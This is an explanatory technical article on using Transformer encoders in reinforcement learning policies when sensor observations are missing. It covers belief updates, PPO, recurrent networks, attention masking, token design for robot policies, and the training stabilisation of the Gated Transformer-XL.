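# Transformers as policy encoders in reinforcement learning: inferring missing observations from history, and the limits of attention over long contexts

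## Why does an agent with missing observations need its history?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many standard algorithms assume that the agent receives all the relevant information about its situation at every step. Real machines rarely do, because sensors fail, camera frames go missing, and some quantities, such as the speed of a joint, may have no sensor. One solution is to give the agent its recent history along with its latest readings, and to process that history with a Transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. Its attention mechanism lets each step in a sequence use information from earlier steps. An older solution uses recurrent networks, which compress the history into a running summary. Both approaches assume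 that the history contains the information missing from the latest readings.

### States, observations and rewards

The usual formal model comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence. At each time step, the world is in some state, which contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a cart on a rail, the state is its position and velocity. The agent takes an action, such as pushing the cart to the left, and receives a number called the reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

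A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards in an episode. Often, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that a run continues after each step, since the expected undiscounted sum of rewards would then equal the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, runs would last about 100 steps on average.

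In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The observation's probabilities depend on the state and the last action, and several states may produce the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where many hallway intersections look alike. If its policy chooses an action from the current observation alone, the robot must do the same thing at every intersection that looks the same. Some randomness in the policy helps the robot escape loops, but to tell the intersections apart it needs its history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step.

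### What a few old readings can supply

Suppose the cart has a position sensor but no speed sensor. The sensor reads 1.00 m and, 0.05 s later, 1.10 m. The agent needs both readings to compute the velocity, which is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 m/s. If the next reading is missing, the agent can use the same two readings to predict a position of 1.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.20 m.

A cruder fix is to repeat the last value received. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, call this untrustworthy in rapidly changing systems. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s, the repeated value is off by 10 cm after one missed reading and by a metre after ten. Extrapolation is more accurate, but only if it also accounts for the actions, because a push during the gap changes the velocity.

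Noise makes the velocity estimate less accurate. If each position reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the difference between two readings has an error of about 1.4 cm. Dividing by 0.05 s gives a velocity error of 0.28 m/s, or 14% of the true speed. Fitting a straight line through five readings reduces the error to about 0.06 m/s, provided the velocity is constant over those 0.2 s. If the cart is accelerating, the older readings bias the estimate towards a speed the cart no longer has. Two readings are therefore enough in principle, but in practice it helps to have more, and how many more depends on the noise and on how fast the velocity changes.

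### The belief update

There is an exact rule for weighing old evidence against new. The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, and Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o in the new state s′. The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The sum over s predicts the new state from the old belief, and multiplying by O corrects that prediction using the new observation.

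Take a valve that is either open or stuck. Whichever state it is in, it stays there for another step with probability 0.9, and the current belief that it is open is 0.8. The prediction for the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the sensor misses that step, there is no correction and the belief stays at 0.74. Now let a reading for that step turn up late, one that has probability 0.7 if the valve is open and 0.2 if it is stuck. The belief becomes 0.7 × 0.74 / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26), or 0.91. (Had the sensor come back only at the following step, a second prediction would first lower the belief to 0.69, and the same reading would lift it to 0.89.)

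With no readings, the belief drifts towards 0.5, reaching 0.60 after five missed steps and 0.53 after ten. By then the history contains almost no information about the valve's current state, so no network can infer that state reliably.

The update can skip the correction for a missed reading only if the probability of losing the reading does not depend on the hidden state, given the readings that did arrive. Wang and colleagues show that this probability then cancels out of the formula. The condition is reasonable for a sensor with a slow sampling rate or a random fault, but it fails for a camera that loses frames mostly when the robot is shaking. Suppose the valve's sensor returns no reading 10% of the time when the valve is open and 30% of the time when it is stuck. A missing reading is then evidence that the valve is stuck, and it lowers the belief that the valve is open from 0.74 to 0.49.

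### Why the belief is enough

To act well, an agent has to consider how uncertain it is about the state, as well as which state is most probable. Beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 in the same state can call for different actions. At 0.51, for example, it may be worth using a step to observe again.

The full belief, however, keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing actions, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic for the history. The expected reward of an action is the average of its rewards over the states, weighted by the belief. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each next observation, and the old belief, the action and that observation determine the next belief. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same best action, and the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs.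 In the valve example, the agent can replace a thousand steps of history with one number.

The belief update requires T and O, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Wang and colleagues had their agent learn an approximate transition model from the incomplete data, and gave the policy the mean and spread of the resulting belief. A more common approach skips the explicit belief and relies on a policy encoder, the part of the policy network that turns the history into a feature vector. The encoder learns from reward alone, together with the layers that choose the action. Its features only need to contain the information required to choose an action, so they may differ from the belief.

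### Actor, critic and the training algorithms

Many training methods use an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the present situation. These can be two networks or two heads on a shared encoder. Training estimates an action's advantage as the difference between how well the action turned out and the critic's estimate, and it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. When observations are incomplete, the critic needs the history as much as the actor does.

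Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method of this type. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to stop any single update from changing the policy too much. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

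where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If an action with an old probability of 0.50 turned out well, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.60 and nothing beyond. The clipping matters a great deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any such restraint.

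PPO is an on-policy method. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then needs a fresh batch. Off-policy methods can also learn from experience that older versions of the policy collected, so they need less new data. The standard example is the deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022, *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*). Other off-policy methods keep a separate actor. Under partial observability, the buffer has to supply stretches of history instead of single states.

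### Recurrent networks as memory

A recurrent network reads the history one step at a time, computing each new hidden state from the previous one and the current input. Cho et al. (2014) write this as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. The belief update has the same form, which is why recurrent networks were the natural first choice for agents with missing observations.

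Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over long spans because the error signal has to travel back through every step. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM to address this problem. An LSTM has an internal memory through which the error can flow at constant strength, and gates, which are learned multipliers that control access to that memory. In the paper, LSTMs learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

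The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of Cho and colleagues is simpler than the long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, with two gates and no separate memory cell. Its update gate z sets the new state to z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate, so the unit keeps its old state across a gap in observations when z is near 1 and overwrites it when z is near 0. Its reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) found that both gated units outperformed plain recurrent units on music and speech data, but could not determine which of the two was better.

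Linear recurrent networks update their hidden state x linearly from the input u, as xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ, and put the nonlinearity in layers between the recurrent ones. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which uses this design. Because the update is linear, a computer can process all steps of a training sequence in parallel, and the eigenvalues of the matrix A directly control how fast old information fades. The closely related state space models derive the same kind of update from a continuous-time equation.

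A linear memory can sometimes track a belief exactly, even though Bayes' rule is not linear. If the valve never changes state, multiplying odds of 4 to 1 that it is open by a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.2 gives odds of 14 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which a linear memory can do. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear memory can reproduce the logarithms of the belief, up to normalisation, when state changes are deterministic. If actions affect those changes, the matrix A has to vary with the action. If the valve instead keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step, the match is no longer exact, because the prediction step mixes probabilities before the logarithm is taken. For nearly deterministic worlds, though, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear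 filter whose error in identifying the state vanishes at the same rate as that of the best possible filter. They also discuss the opposite extreme, where history is useless to every kind of memory. If the valve changed state with probability 0.5 at every step, the prediction would be 0.5 whatever came before.

### How much history does a task require?

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) distinguishes a policy's context length from its memory length. Context length is the number of recent steps the policy receives. Memory length is the smallest n such that the policy's action depends only on the last n of those steps. For example, a policy that receives 64 steps but uses only the last two has a context length of 64 and a memory length of 2.

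The memory length that a good policy needs is hard to compute directly, so Ni and colleagues bound it with two properties of the task. The reward memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does. The transition memory length is the same thing for the next observation. Their theorem covers whichever optimal policies have the shortest memory:

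policy memory length ≤ value memory length ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length)

The middle term is the number of recent steps needed to work out the policy's expected return. The left-hand inequality holds because an agent could pick the action with the highest expected return. If that took fewer steps of history than the policy uses, the agent would have an equally good policy with a shorter memory, which contradicts the starting assumption that none exists. The right-hand inequality follows from writing the expected return as a sum over future steps. Each term depends on the history only through rewards, next observations and the policy's own later choices. Those later choices depend on one fewer step of the current history than the policy's full memory, so they cannot set the limit.

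The bound can be very loose. In a card task called Repeat First, the reward depends on whether the action matches the first card of the episode, so the reward memory length spans the whole episode, up to 831 steps. An optimal policy needs a memory length of only 2, because it can repeat its previous correct action.

These definitions separate two kinds of task that are both called "partially observable", and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The first is short gap-filling, where the hidden quantity keeps changing and can be inferred from recent readings but not old ones. In simulated robot tasks that hide all velocities, Ni and colleagues put the memory length at 2, in episodes of 1,000 steps, for the reason the cart illustrated. The second is long-term recall of a fact that never changes. In their Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the goal's location once, at the start,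 then walks down a corridor and must turn toward the goal at the end. The memory length is the whole episode, which they extended to 1,500 steps. The goal's location is like a valve with a persistence of 1, because the agent's belief about it stays valid through a gap of any length.

Sensor dropout is closer to the first kind, but the context it requires grows with the length of the gap. If the cart's position sensor has returned nothing for k steps, counting the present one, the last two good readings are k and k + 1 steps back, so the policy needs k + 2 steps of context, including the actions taken during the gap. A context length of 64, which Ni and colleagues used for the robot tasks, would cover a gap of up to 62 steps, or about three seconds at the cart's sampling rate. These figures apply only to perfect readings. The measure doesn't account for noise, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge,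 or for how much information the policy has to hold. With a noisy sensor, every earlier reading adds a little information, so the context required under the strict definition can be the entire history even when the last dozen steps contain nearly everything useful.

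## How is a causal Transformer placed inside a policy network?

A Transformer carries no hidden state from one step to the next, so a policy that uses one has to store its recent history and reprocess the whole window at every control step. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) built such a policy for simulated robots with unreliable sensors and trained it with PPO on 16-step sequences. The network is tiny by language-model standards, with a two-layer encoder that represents each time step as a vector of 128 numbers.

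### From sensor readings to tokens

At each step, the control program adds the newest observation to a buffer and drops the oldest. With a context length of 16, the buffer holds the present observation and the 15 before it. A learned linear map turns each observation into a vector whose length matches the Transformer's hidden size. The Transformer processes these vectors as tokens, each representing one time step rather than the piece of a word that a token usually represents in a language model.

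A failed sensor leaves a gap in the observation, but the linear map needs a number in every position. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues fill the gap with zero and append a binary mask that marks which sensors have failed. Zero alone would be misleading, because the training code rescales each sensor's readings to have a mean of zero, so a working sensor can also give zero. Suppose the cart's position has a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A cart at 2 m gives an input of 2.0. If the sensor then fails, the input drops to 0, as if the cart had jumped back to 1 m within 0.05 s. The mask distinguishes a failed sensor from a real reading of 1 m, but it doubles the length of the input. It also preserves any information in the failure itself, as with the camera that loses frames mostly when the robot is shaking.

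Another option is a learned placeholder. *RoboDreamer* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot's walking policy around a state space model, replaces the latest one to five observations in some training histories with learned vectors. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method for recordings of human walking, which contain no motor commands. A placeholder works well when everything of one kind is missing, but if only one sensor out of twenty fails, flags are better because replacing the whole observation would discard nineteen good readings.

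The flags can also enter the network later. *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (Pasqual, Tomasetto and colleagues, 2026) tests four Transformer variants, which apply the mask to the input channels, to the hidden vectors, or to the attention computation in a fixed or a learned form. These variants outperformed standard ways of filling the gaps, such as inserting the mean or repeating the last value. The task was to reconstruct fluid and ocean states from a few sensors, with no actions to choose, so the result supports marking the gaps but doesn't show which variant is best for control.

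The network also adds a positional encoding to each token, a vector that depends on the token's place in the window. Attention by itself ignores order, so without this encoding, readings of 1.00 m and then 1.10 m would look the same as 1.10 m and then 1.00 m, although the cart is moving in opposite directions in the two cases.

### Self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation, and its core computation is the same in a robot policy. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows to it:

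Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √dₖ ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted average of the values.

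Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Without this division, scores for vectors with 64 entries would typically be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Nearly all the weight would go to one token, and almost no gradient would pass through the softmax.

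A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then joins and mixes their outputs. Each one is an attention head. A single head can only return an average of what it retrieves, whereas two heads can fetch two readings and keep them apart. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Attention moves information between time steps, and the feed-forward network processes the result. Both add their output to their input, so each token keeps its own content while gaining information from others. The next layer repeats this on the updated tokens.

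### A window with one missing reading

In the cart example with a context length of three, the position sensor reads 1.00 m at step 1 and 1.10 m at step 2, then fails at step 3, the present. Each token contains the reading, a flag (1 if the reading arrived) and three numbers that mark the step. In this hand-built attention head, the value is the reading, and the key is the flag and the three step numbers.

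The current token's query is (24, 0, 8, 0). The 24 raises the score of every step with a valid reading, and the 8 raises the score of step 2 by a smaller amount. Each key has four entries, so attention divides the scores by √4 = 2.

| Step | Reading | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 12 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1.10 m | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 16 | 0.982 |
| 3 (present) | missing, set to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.000 |

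The head returns 0.018 × 1.00 + 0.982 × 1.10 = 1.098 m, which is nearly the last good reading. A second head with the query (24, 8, 0, 0) puts most of its weight on step 1 and returns 1.002 m. The feed-forward network can extrapolate from these two values to 2 × 1.098 − 1.002 ≈ 1.19 m, close to the 1.20 m expected at constant velocity.

The same weights also work for a longer gap. If the reading at step 2 had failed too, its flag would be 0 and its score in the first head would fall from 16 to 4. Both heads would then put more than 99.9% of their attention weight on step 1, which holds the only reading left in the window, and the estimate would repeat that reading, 1.00 m.

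With a longer window, it could do better. Constant velocity means that each position is twice the previous one minus the one before that, or xₜ = 2xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂. Applying the rule to xₜ₋₁ as well gives xₜ = 3xₜ₋₂ − 2xₜ₋₃, which doesn't need the latest reading. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that when the immediately preceding values are missing, trained Transformers can retrieve values from other positions and apply an equivalent formula. Longer runs of missing values made learning harder, but deeper models learned in cases where shallower ones struggled. These sequences followed recurrence rules, however, while a robot's motion also depends on its actions and on collisions.

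### Padding masks and causal masks

At the start of an episode, most of the buffer is empty. A padding mask sets the scores of the empty slots to −∞ before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. With a context length of 16, for example, thirteen slots are empty at the third step. Without the mask, they would take 81% of the weight if all scores were equal.

A causal mask uses the same trick to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid robot on its feet after a push, writes it as a matrix M inside the softmax:

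softmax( QKᵀ / √dₖ + M ) V, where Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if j > i, and 0 otherwise

Whether a policy needs a causal mask depends on how many actions it computes in one pass through the network. If it computes only the current action, a padding mask is enough, because the buffer contains no future tokens. At step 16, for example, the token for step 5 can safely attend to the token for step 9, since the robot has already made both observations. A padding mask is the only mask that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues describe for their Transformer.

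The Transformer needs a causal mask if one pass produces an action at every position, so that a 16-step stretch yields 16 training examples. The output at step 5 must not depend on the observation at step 6. Without the mask, the network could learn to fill in a missing observation at step 5 by averaging those at steps 4 and 6, which works in training but is impossible on the robot, where step 6 has not happened yet.

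The leak would also distort PPO's probability ratio and advantage estimates. The robot chose its action at step 5 without observation 6. If the training pass includes that observation, the recomputed probability of the action can differ from the recorded one before PPO has changed any weights, so the ratio r no longer measures a change in the policy. If the robot falls at step 6, a critic with access to observation 6 already predicts a low return at step 5, and the estimated advantage of the action that caused the fall shrinks towards zero.

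During pre-training on recorded walks, the 2024 walking policy of Radosavovic and colleagues predicts the next observation and action at every position, so the causal mask is essential. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, it produces only the latest action. For reinforcement learning alone, training on every position may be unnecessary. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, found that it added computation without improving performance, provided that the last-position version also trained on the early steps of each episode.

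Many policies, including RecoverFormer, keep a causal mask even though they use only the last output. With a single layer, the mask makes no difference to that output, because the last token can attend to everything anyway. With more layers, the mask prevents older tokens from exchanging information in both directions before the last token draws on them. It also keeps the vectors of old tokens from depending on new observations, so a program could in principle store these vectors instead of recomputing them. RecoverFormer can't reuse them this way, because each observation moves back one slot at every step and receives a different positional vector.

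### Reading out one feature vector

The encoder produces 16 vectors, one per time step, but the layers that choose the action take only one. The simplest readout uses the last token's vector. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) lists the mean, the sum and the elementwise maximum of the vectors as the other common choices. The mean gives each step a weight of 1/16, regardless of how useful that step is.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use learned attention pooling, which computes the weights from the vectors hᵢ themselves:

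eᵢ = w·hᵢ + b, αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), z = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The sums run over the filled slots, and z is the feature vector. The constant b cancels because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. Training adjusts w, which then stays the same for every window.

With last-token readout, all information reaches the output through the present token. If most sensors have just failed, that token starts with little more than flags and a position, and it must gather the rest through attention. Pooling connects older, more complete tokens directly to the output. Its weakness is that w is fixed, so the present situation can influence the weights only through what the encoder has already encoded in each hᵢ.

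Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, argues against a fixed query for this reason and recommends using the current state's vector instead. In one experiment, PPO trained a simulated predator to chase prey in settings with increasing numbers of irrelevant obstacles in its observations. From the least to the most cluttered setting, the final reward fell by 77% with mean pooling, 61% with maximum pooling, and 51% when the predator's own token was the query. With a fixed learned token, the closest of these methods to a fixed w, the reward fell by 70%.

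This is only indirect evidence for policies with missing sensors. The tokens in that experiment were objects at a single moment, and the predator's own token always contained useful information, which the current observation may not when many sensors have failed. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues report no comparison between pooling and last-token readout, so it is unclear how much this choice affects their policy's performance.

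### From features to an action

The feature vector goes to two small networks, the actor and critic heads. For continuous control, the actor head usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each motor command. During training, the program samples the action from this distribution so that the robot explores, and in evaluation Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use the mean. The critic head outputs one number, the expected return. The robot carries out the action, the sensors deliver the next observation, and the buffer moves forward one step.

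RecoverFormer attaches the actor and critic heads to one encoder. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the actor and critic separate weights, as does the 2024 version. In the 2024 model, the critic receives the simulator's complete state. A real robot could never supply this, but the critic is used only in training. A critic that receives the complete state doesn't need the history, though the actor still does.

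### What belongs in a token?

A window of observations alone omits the agent's own pushes, which are needed to extrapolate the cart's motion. In simulated robot tasks with all velocities hidden, Kachaev and colleagues compared four ways of supplying more information. They trained the policies with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, using a context length of 10 and choosing the action from the Transformer's last output.

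| Variant | Sequence for ten steps | Past actions? | Rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 10 observation tokens | no | no |
| Interleaved | 10 observation and 9 action tokens, alternating | yes | no |
| Concatenated embeddings | 10 tokens, each joining an observation, the previous action and a reward | yes | yes |
| Cross-attention | 9 action tokens, which attend to each other and then to 10 observations | yes | no |

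Adding actions and rewards to the observations improved performance, and the concatenated version did best. Kachaev and colleagues attribute this advantage of concatenation partly to its uniform tokens. When each token contains everything about one step, attention only has to relate different time steps, whereas in the interleaved version it must also match each action to its observation. On fully observable versions of the tasks, observations alone were sufficient.

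The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of concatenation, because the best-performing variant is also the only one that receives rewards. In simulated running tasks, the reward usually depends on forward speed, which is one of the hidden quantities, so the reward may have revealed some of the missing information. A real robot often can't compute its training reward. Each variant was run only three times. The case for including past actions is still fairly good, since the belief update also uses them, but the case for concatenation over interleaving is weaker.

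### Robot policies compared

The humanoid policies and *DexFormer* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a policy for robotic hands, all put the previous action in the same token as the observation. None of them includes the reward. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also leave out actions, so their buffer contains only observations.

| Policy | Task | Context length | Content of a token | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
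| Radosavovic and colleagues, 2023, and Radosavovic and colleagues, 2024 | Walking on a Digit humanoid | 16 steps (0.32 s) | Body readings, velocity commands and the previous action | 4 layers, width 192 |
| DexFormer, Zhang and colleagues | Grasping with different robotic hands | 5 steps | 377 numbers, including 192 for a 3D scan and 27 for the previous action | 3 layers |
| RecoverFormer, Liu | Recovering from pushes on a simulated G1 humanoid | 50 steps (1 s) | 106 numbers, including 29 for the previous action | 4 layers, width 256 |
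| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | Simulated running and hopping with failing sensors | 16 steps in training | Sensor readings and failure flags | 2 layers, width 128 |

Both Radosavovic models have 1.4 million parameters, and the 2024 one runs on the processor of the robot's onboard computer, 50 times a second. Windows this short also keep attention cheap. The number of scores grows with the square of the context length, from 256 per head for 16 steps to 2,500 for 50. But Vaswani and colleagues point out that a self-attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one as long as the sequence is shorter than the width of its vectors, which is true of every policy in the table whose width is given. (That comparison is for a whole sequence. On a running robot, a recurrent network processes only the newest step, while these Transformers process the full window again.)

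The robots in the first three rows measure their joint velocities directly, and history helps their policies infer things that no sensor measures, such as the slope of the ground, the friction under the feet, or the lengths and masses of a hand's parts. These change slowly or not at all, so old readings stay useful for longer than they do for inferring a joint position lost to sensor dropout. When Zhang and colleagues compared one step of history with five, average grasping success rose from 73.0% to 77.5%. Most of the gain came from the Allegro hand, which improved from 56% to 74% in its standard form, while success with the RAPID hand fell from 78% to 72%.

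## What makes these policies hard to train, and what stabilises them?

Early attempts to give reinforcement learning agents a Transformer memory failed on very simple problems. One was the bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, and each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that Transformers couldn't solve bandit tasks in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017), and that Mishra's team suspected the architecture was unsuited to sequential information. Mishra and colleagues instead interleaved attention with convolutions over time, which combine each step with particular earlier steps. With 50 arms and 1,000 pulls, their network earned an average reward of 890, against 847 for an LSTM and 500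 for random choice.

A better explanation for failing at bandits than a poor sense of order is that a good solution existed and training didn't find it. The reward probabilities stay fixed within an episode, so the agent only needs to know how often each arm has and hasn't given a reward, and the order doesn't matter.

Parisotto and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer Transformer on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. The Transformer scored 5 after 10 billion steps, while an LSTM scored 99. A small rearrangement of the Transformer's layers, with no change in the number of parameters, raised its score to 107.

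### Shifting data and noisy targets

Training transformers takes some care even in supervised learning, where engineers typically use a learning rate schedule or specially chosen initial weights. Parisotto and colleagues concluded that these measures were not enough for reinforcement learning.

These policies are hard to train partly because the agent's policy determines its training data, whereas a translation model trains on the same sentences however badly it translates them. A robot that falls after one second collects data only about that second, and if a bad update makes it fall sooner, the next batch contains even less about walking. When the robot improves, it enters situations that its attention layers have never processed. PPO's clipping slows these shifts in the data but doesn't prevent them.

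The training signal is also much noisier than in supervised learning. Suppose one arm of a bandit pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. A supervised learner could receive the label "choose the first arm", but a reinforcement learner gets only wins and losses. It needs about 200 pulls of each arm before the expected difference between their average payouts is twice its standard error. In longer tasks, the return also depends on everything the agent does later, which adds noise.

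Many critics are also hard to train because their targets contain their own estimates. They learn to predict the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, a method called bootstrapping. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 10 too high, every target is 9.9 too high, so even fitting the targets perfectly removes only 1% of the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bootstrapping is especially delicate when combined with neural networks and off-policy data, and that the usual remedies reduce the instability but don't eliminate it.

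Bootstrapping can cause trouble even when the data don't shift. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, trained Transformer critics on fixed datasets of simulated manipulation and puzzle tasks. In one set of tasks, average success fell from 46% to 6% as the critic grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters. The larger critics put most of their attention on a handful of tokens. Dong and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the attention weights a:

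H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

Attention entropy is log n if n tokens have equal weights, and 0 if one token has all the weight. Adding a loss that steered each layer's entropy towards a target value reversed the trend, and performance rose by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest. Attention collapse is therefore a likely cause of the failure as well as a symptom. But the tokens in these critics were the individual numbers in one state and action, so the result may not carry over to attention over time. The critics that failed were also far larger than the robot policies described earlier, which have around a million parameters.

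### Moving the layer normalisation

The rearrangement that rescued the Transformer on DMLab-30 concerns layer normalisation, an operation that shifts and rescales each token's vector to have mean 0 and variance 1. It keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also discards information about their overall size. Both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), for example. (Learned multipliers and offsets usually follow, but they are the same for every token.)

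A standard Transformer layer adds the output of attention to its input E and then normalises the sum:

Y = LayerNorm(E + Attention(E))

It does the same after the feed-forward network, so in a 12-layer model, every observation passes through 24 normalisations on its way to the actor and critic. Parisotto and colleagues normalised only the copy of the input that enters attention:

Y = E + ReLU(Attention(LayerNorm(E)))

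The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, separates two linear operations that the new order would otherwise put in a row. With the same change around the feed-forward network, the original vector can pass from the first layer to the last through additions alone.

Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because the agent can learn simple reactions before it learns to use its history. If the attention and feed-forward outputs are close to zero at first, the actor and critic receive little more than the current observation, so the policy starts out almost memoryless. The cart's controller, for instance, could first learn to push left when the cart is too far to the right, and only later learn to estimate the cart's speed from earlier readings.

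### Adding gates

The full architecture, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), also replaces the two additions in each layer with gates. The "XL" comes from Transformer-XL, where each layer stores its vectors from earlier steps so later steps can attend to them without recomputation. Gradients don't flow back into this stored memory during training.

Let x be the vector that bypasses attention or the feed-forward network, and let y be the output of that component after the ReLU. The gate combines them using the equations of a GRU:

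r = σ(W₁y + U₁x)

z = σ(W₂y + U₂x − b)

ĥ = tanh(W₃y + U₃(r ⊙ x))

output = (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ ĥ

Here σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the W and U matrices are learned. In GTrXL, x replaces the hidden state that an ordinary GRU carries over from the previous time step. It comes from earlier in the network at the same time step, so the gate controls how much each layer changes a token. In these equations, z is the share of the new candidate ĥ, whereas in the GRU described earlier it was the share of the old state.

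The bias b sets how far the gates are open at the start. If the other terms are near zero, b = 2 gives z = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, so each gate passes on 88% of x. With b = 0, it passes on half. A four-layer network has eight gates in a row, and the direct path retains 0.88⁸ ≈ 36% of the original vector in the first case and 0.4% in the second. (Some of x also gets through inside ĥ.)

Parisotto and colleagues compared these two settings by training a four-layer GTrXL ten times with each. The agent had to find an apple in a maze and return to it repeatedly. The runs with b = 2 learned considerably faster. This fits the idea that agents should start out nearly memoryless, but a strong direct path also carries gradients back to the early layers more easily, which could also explain the result.

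### What the ablations found

Parisotto and colleagues trained six to eight runs of each variant on DMLab-30. They also trained several of the models on the maze task with 25 different training settings and counted the runs in which the loss diverged to infinity.

| Model | Parameters | DMLab-30 score | Diverged on the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 3 layers | 9 million | 99.3 | 0% |
| Standard Transformer-XL | 29 million | 5.0 | 0% |
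| With normalisation moved | 29 million | 107.0 | 16% |
| With normalisation moved and output gates | 35 million | 112.8 | 12% |
| GTrXL with GRU-type gates | 66 million | 117.6 | 0% |
| The same, half the width | 22 million | 111.5 | not reported |

Moving the normalisation accounts for 102 points of the 113-point gap between the standard model and GTrXL. The GRU-type gates add the remaining 11 but more than double the number of parameters. The half-width version is a fairer test of the gates because it has fewer parameters than the ungated model, and it still scores 4.5 points more.

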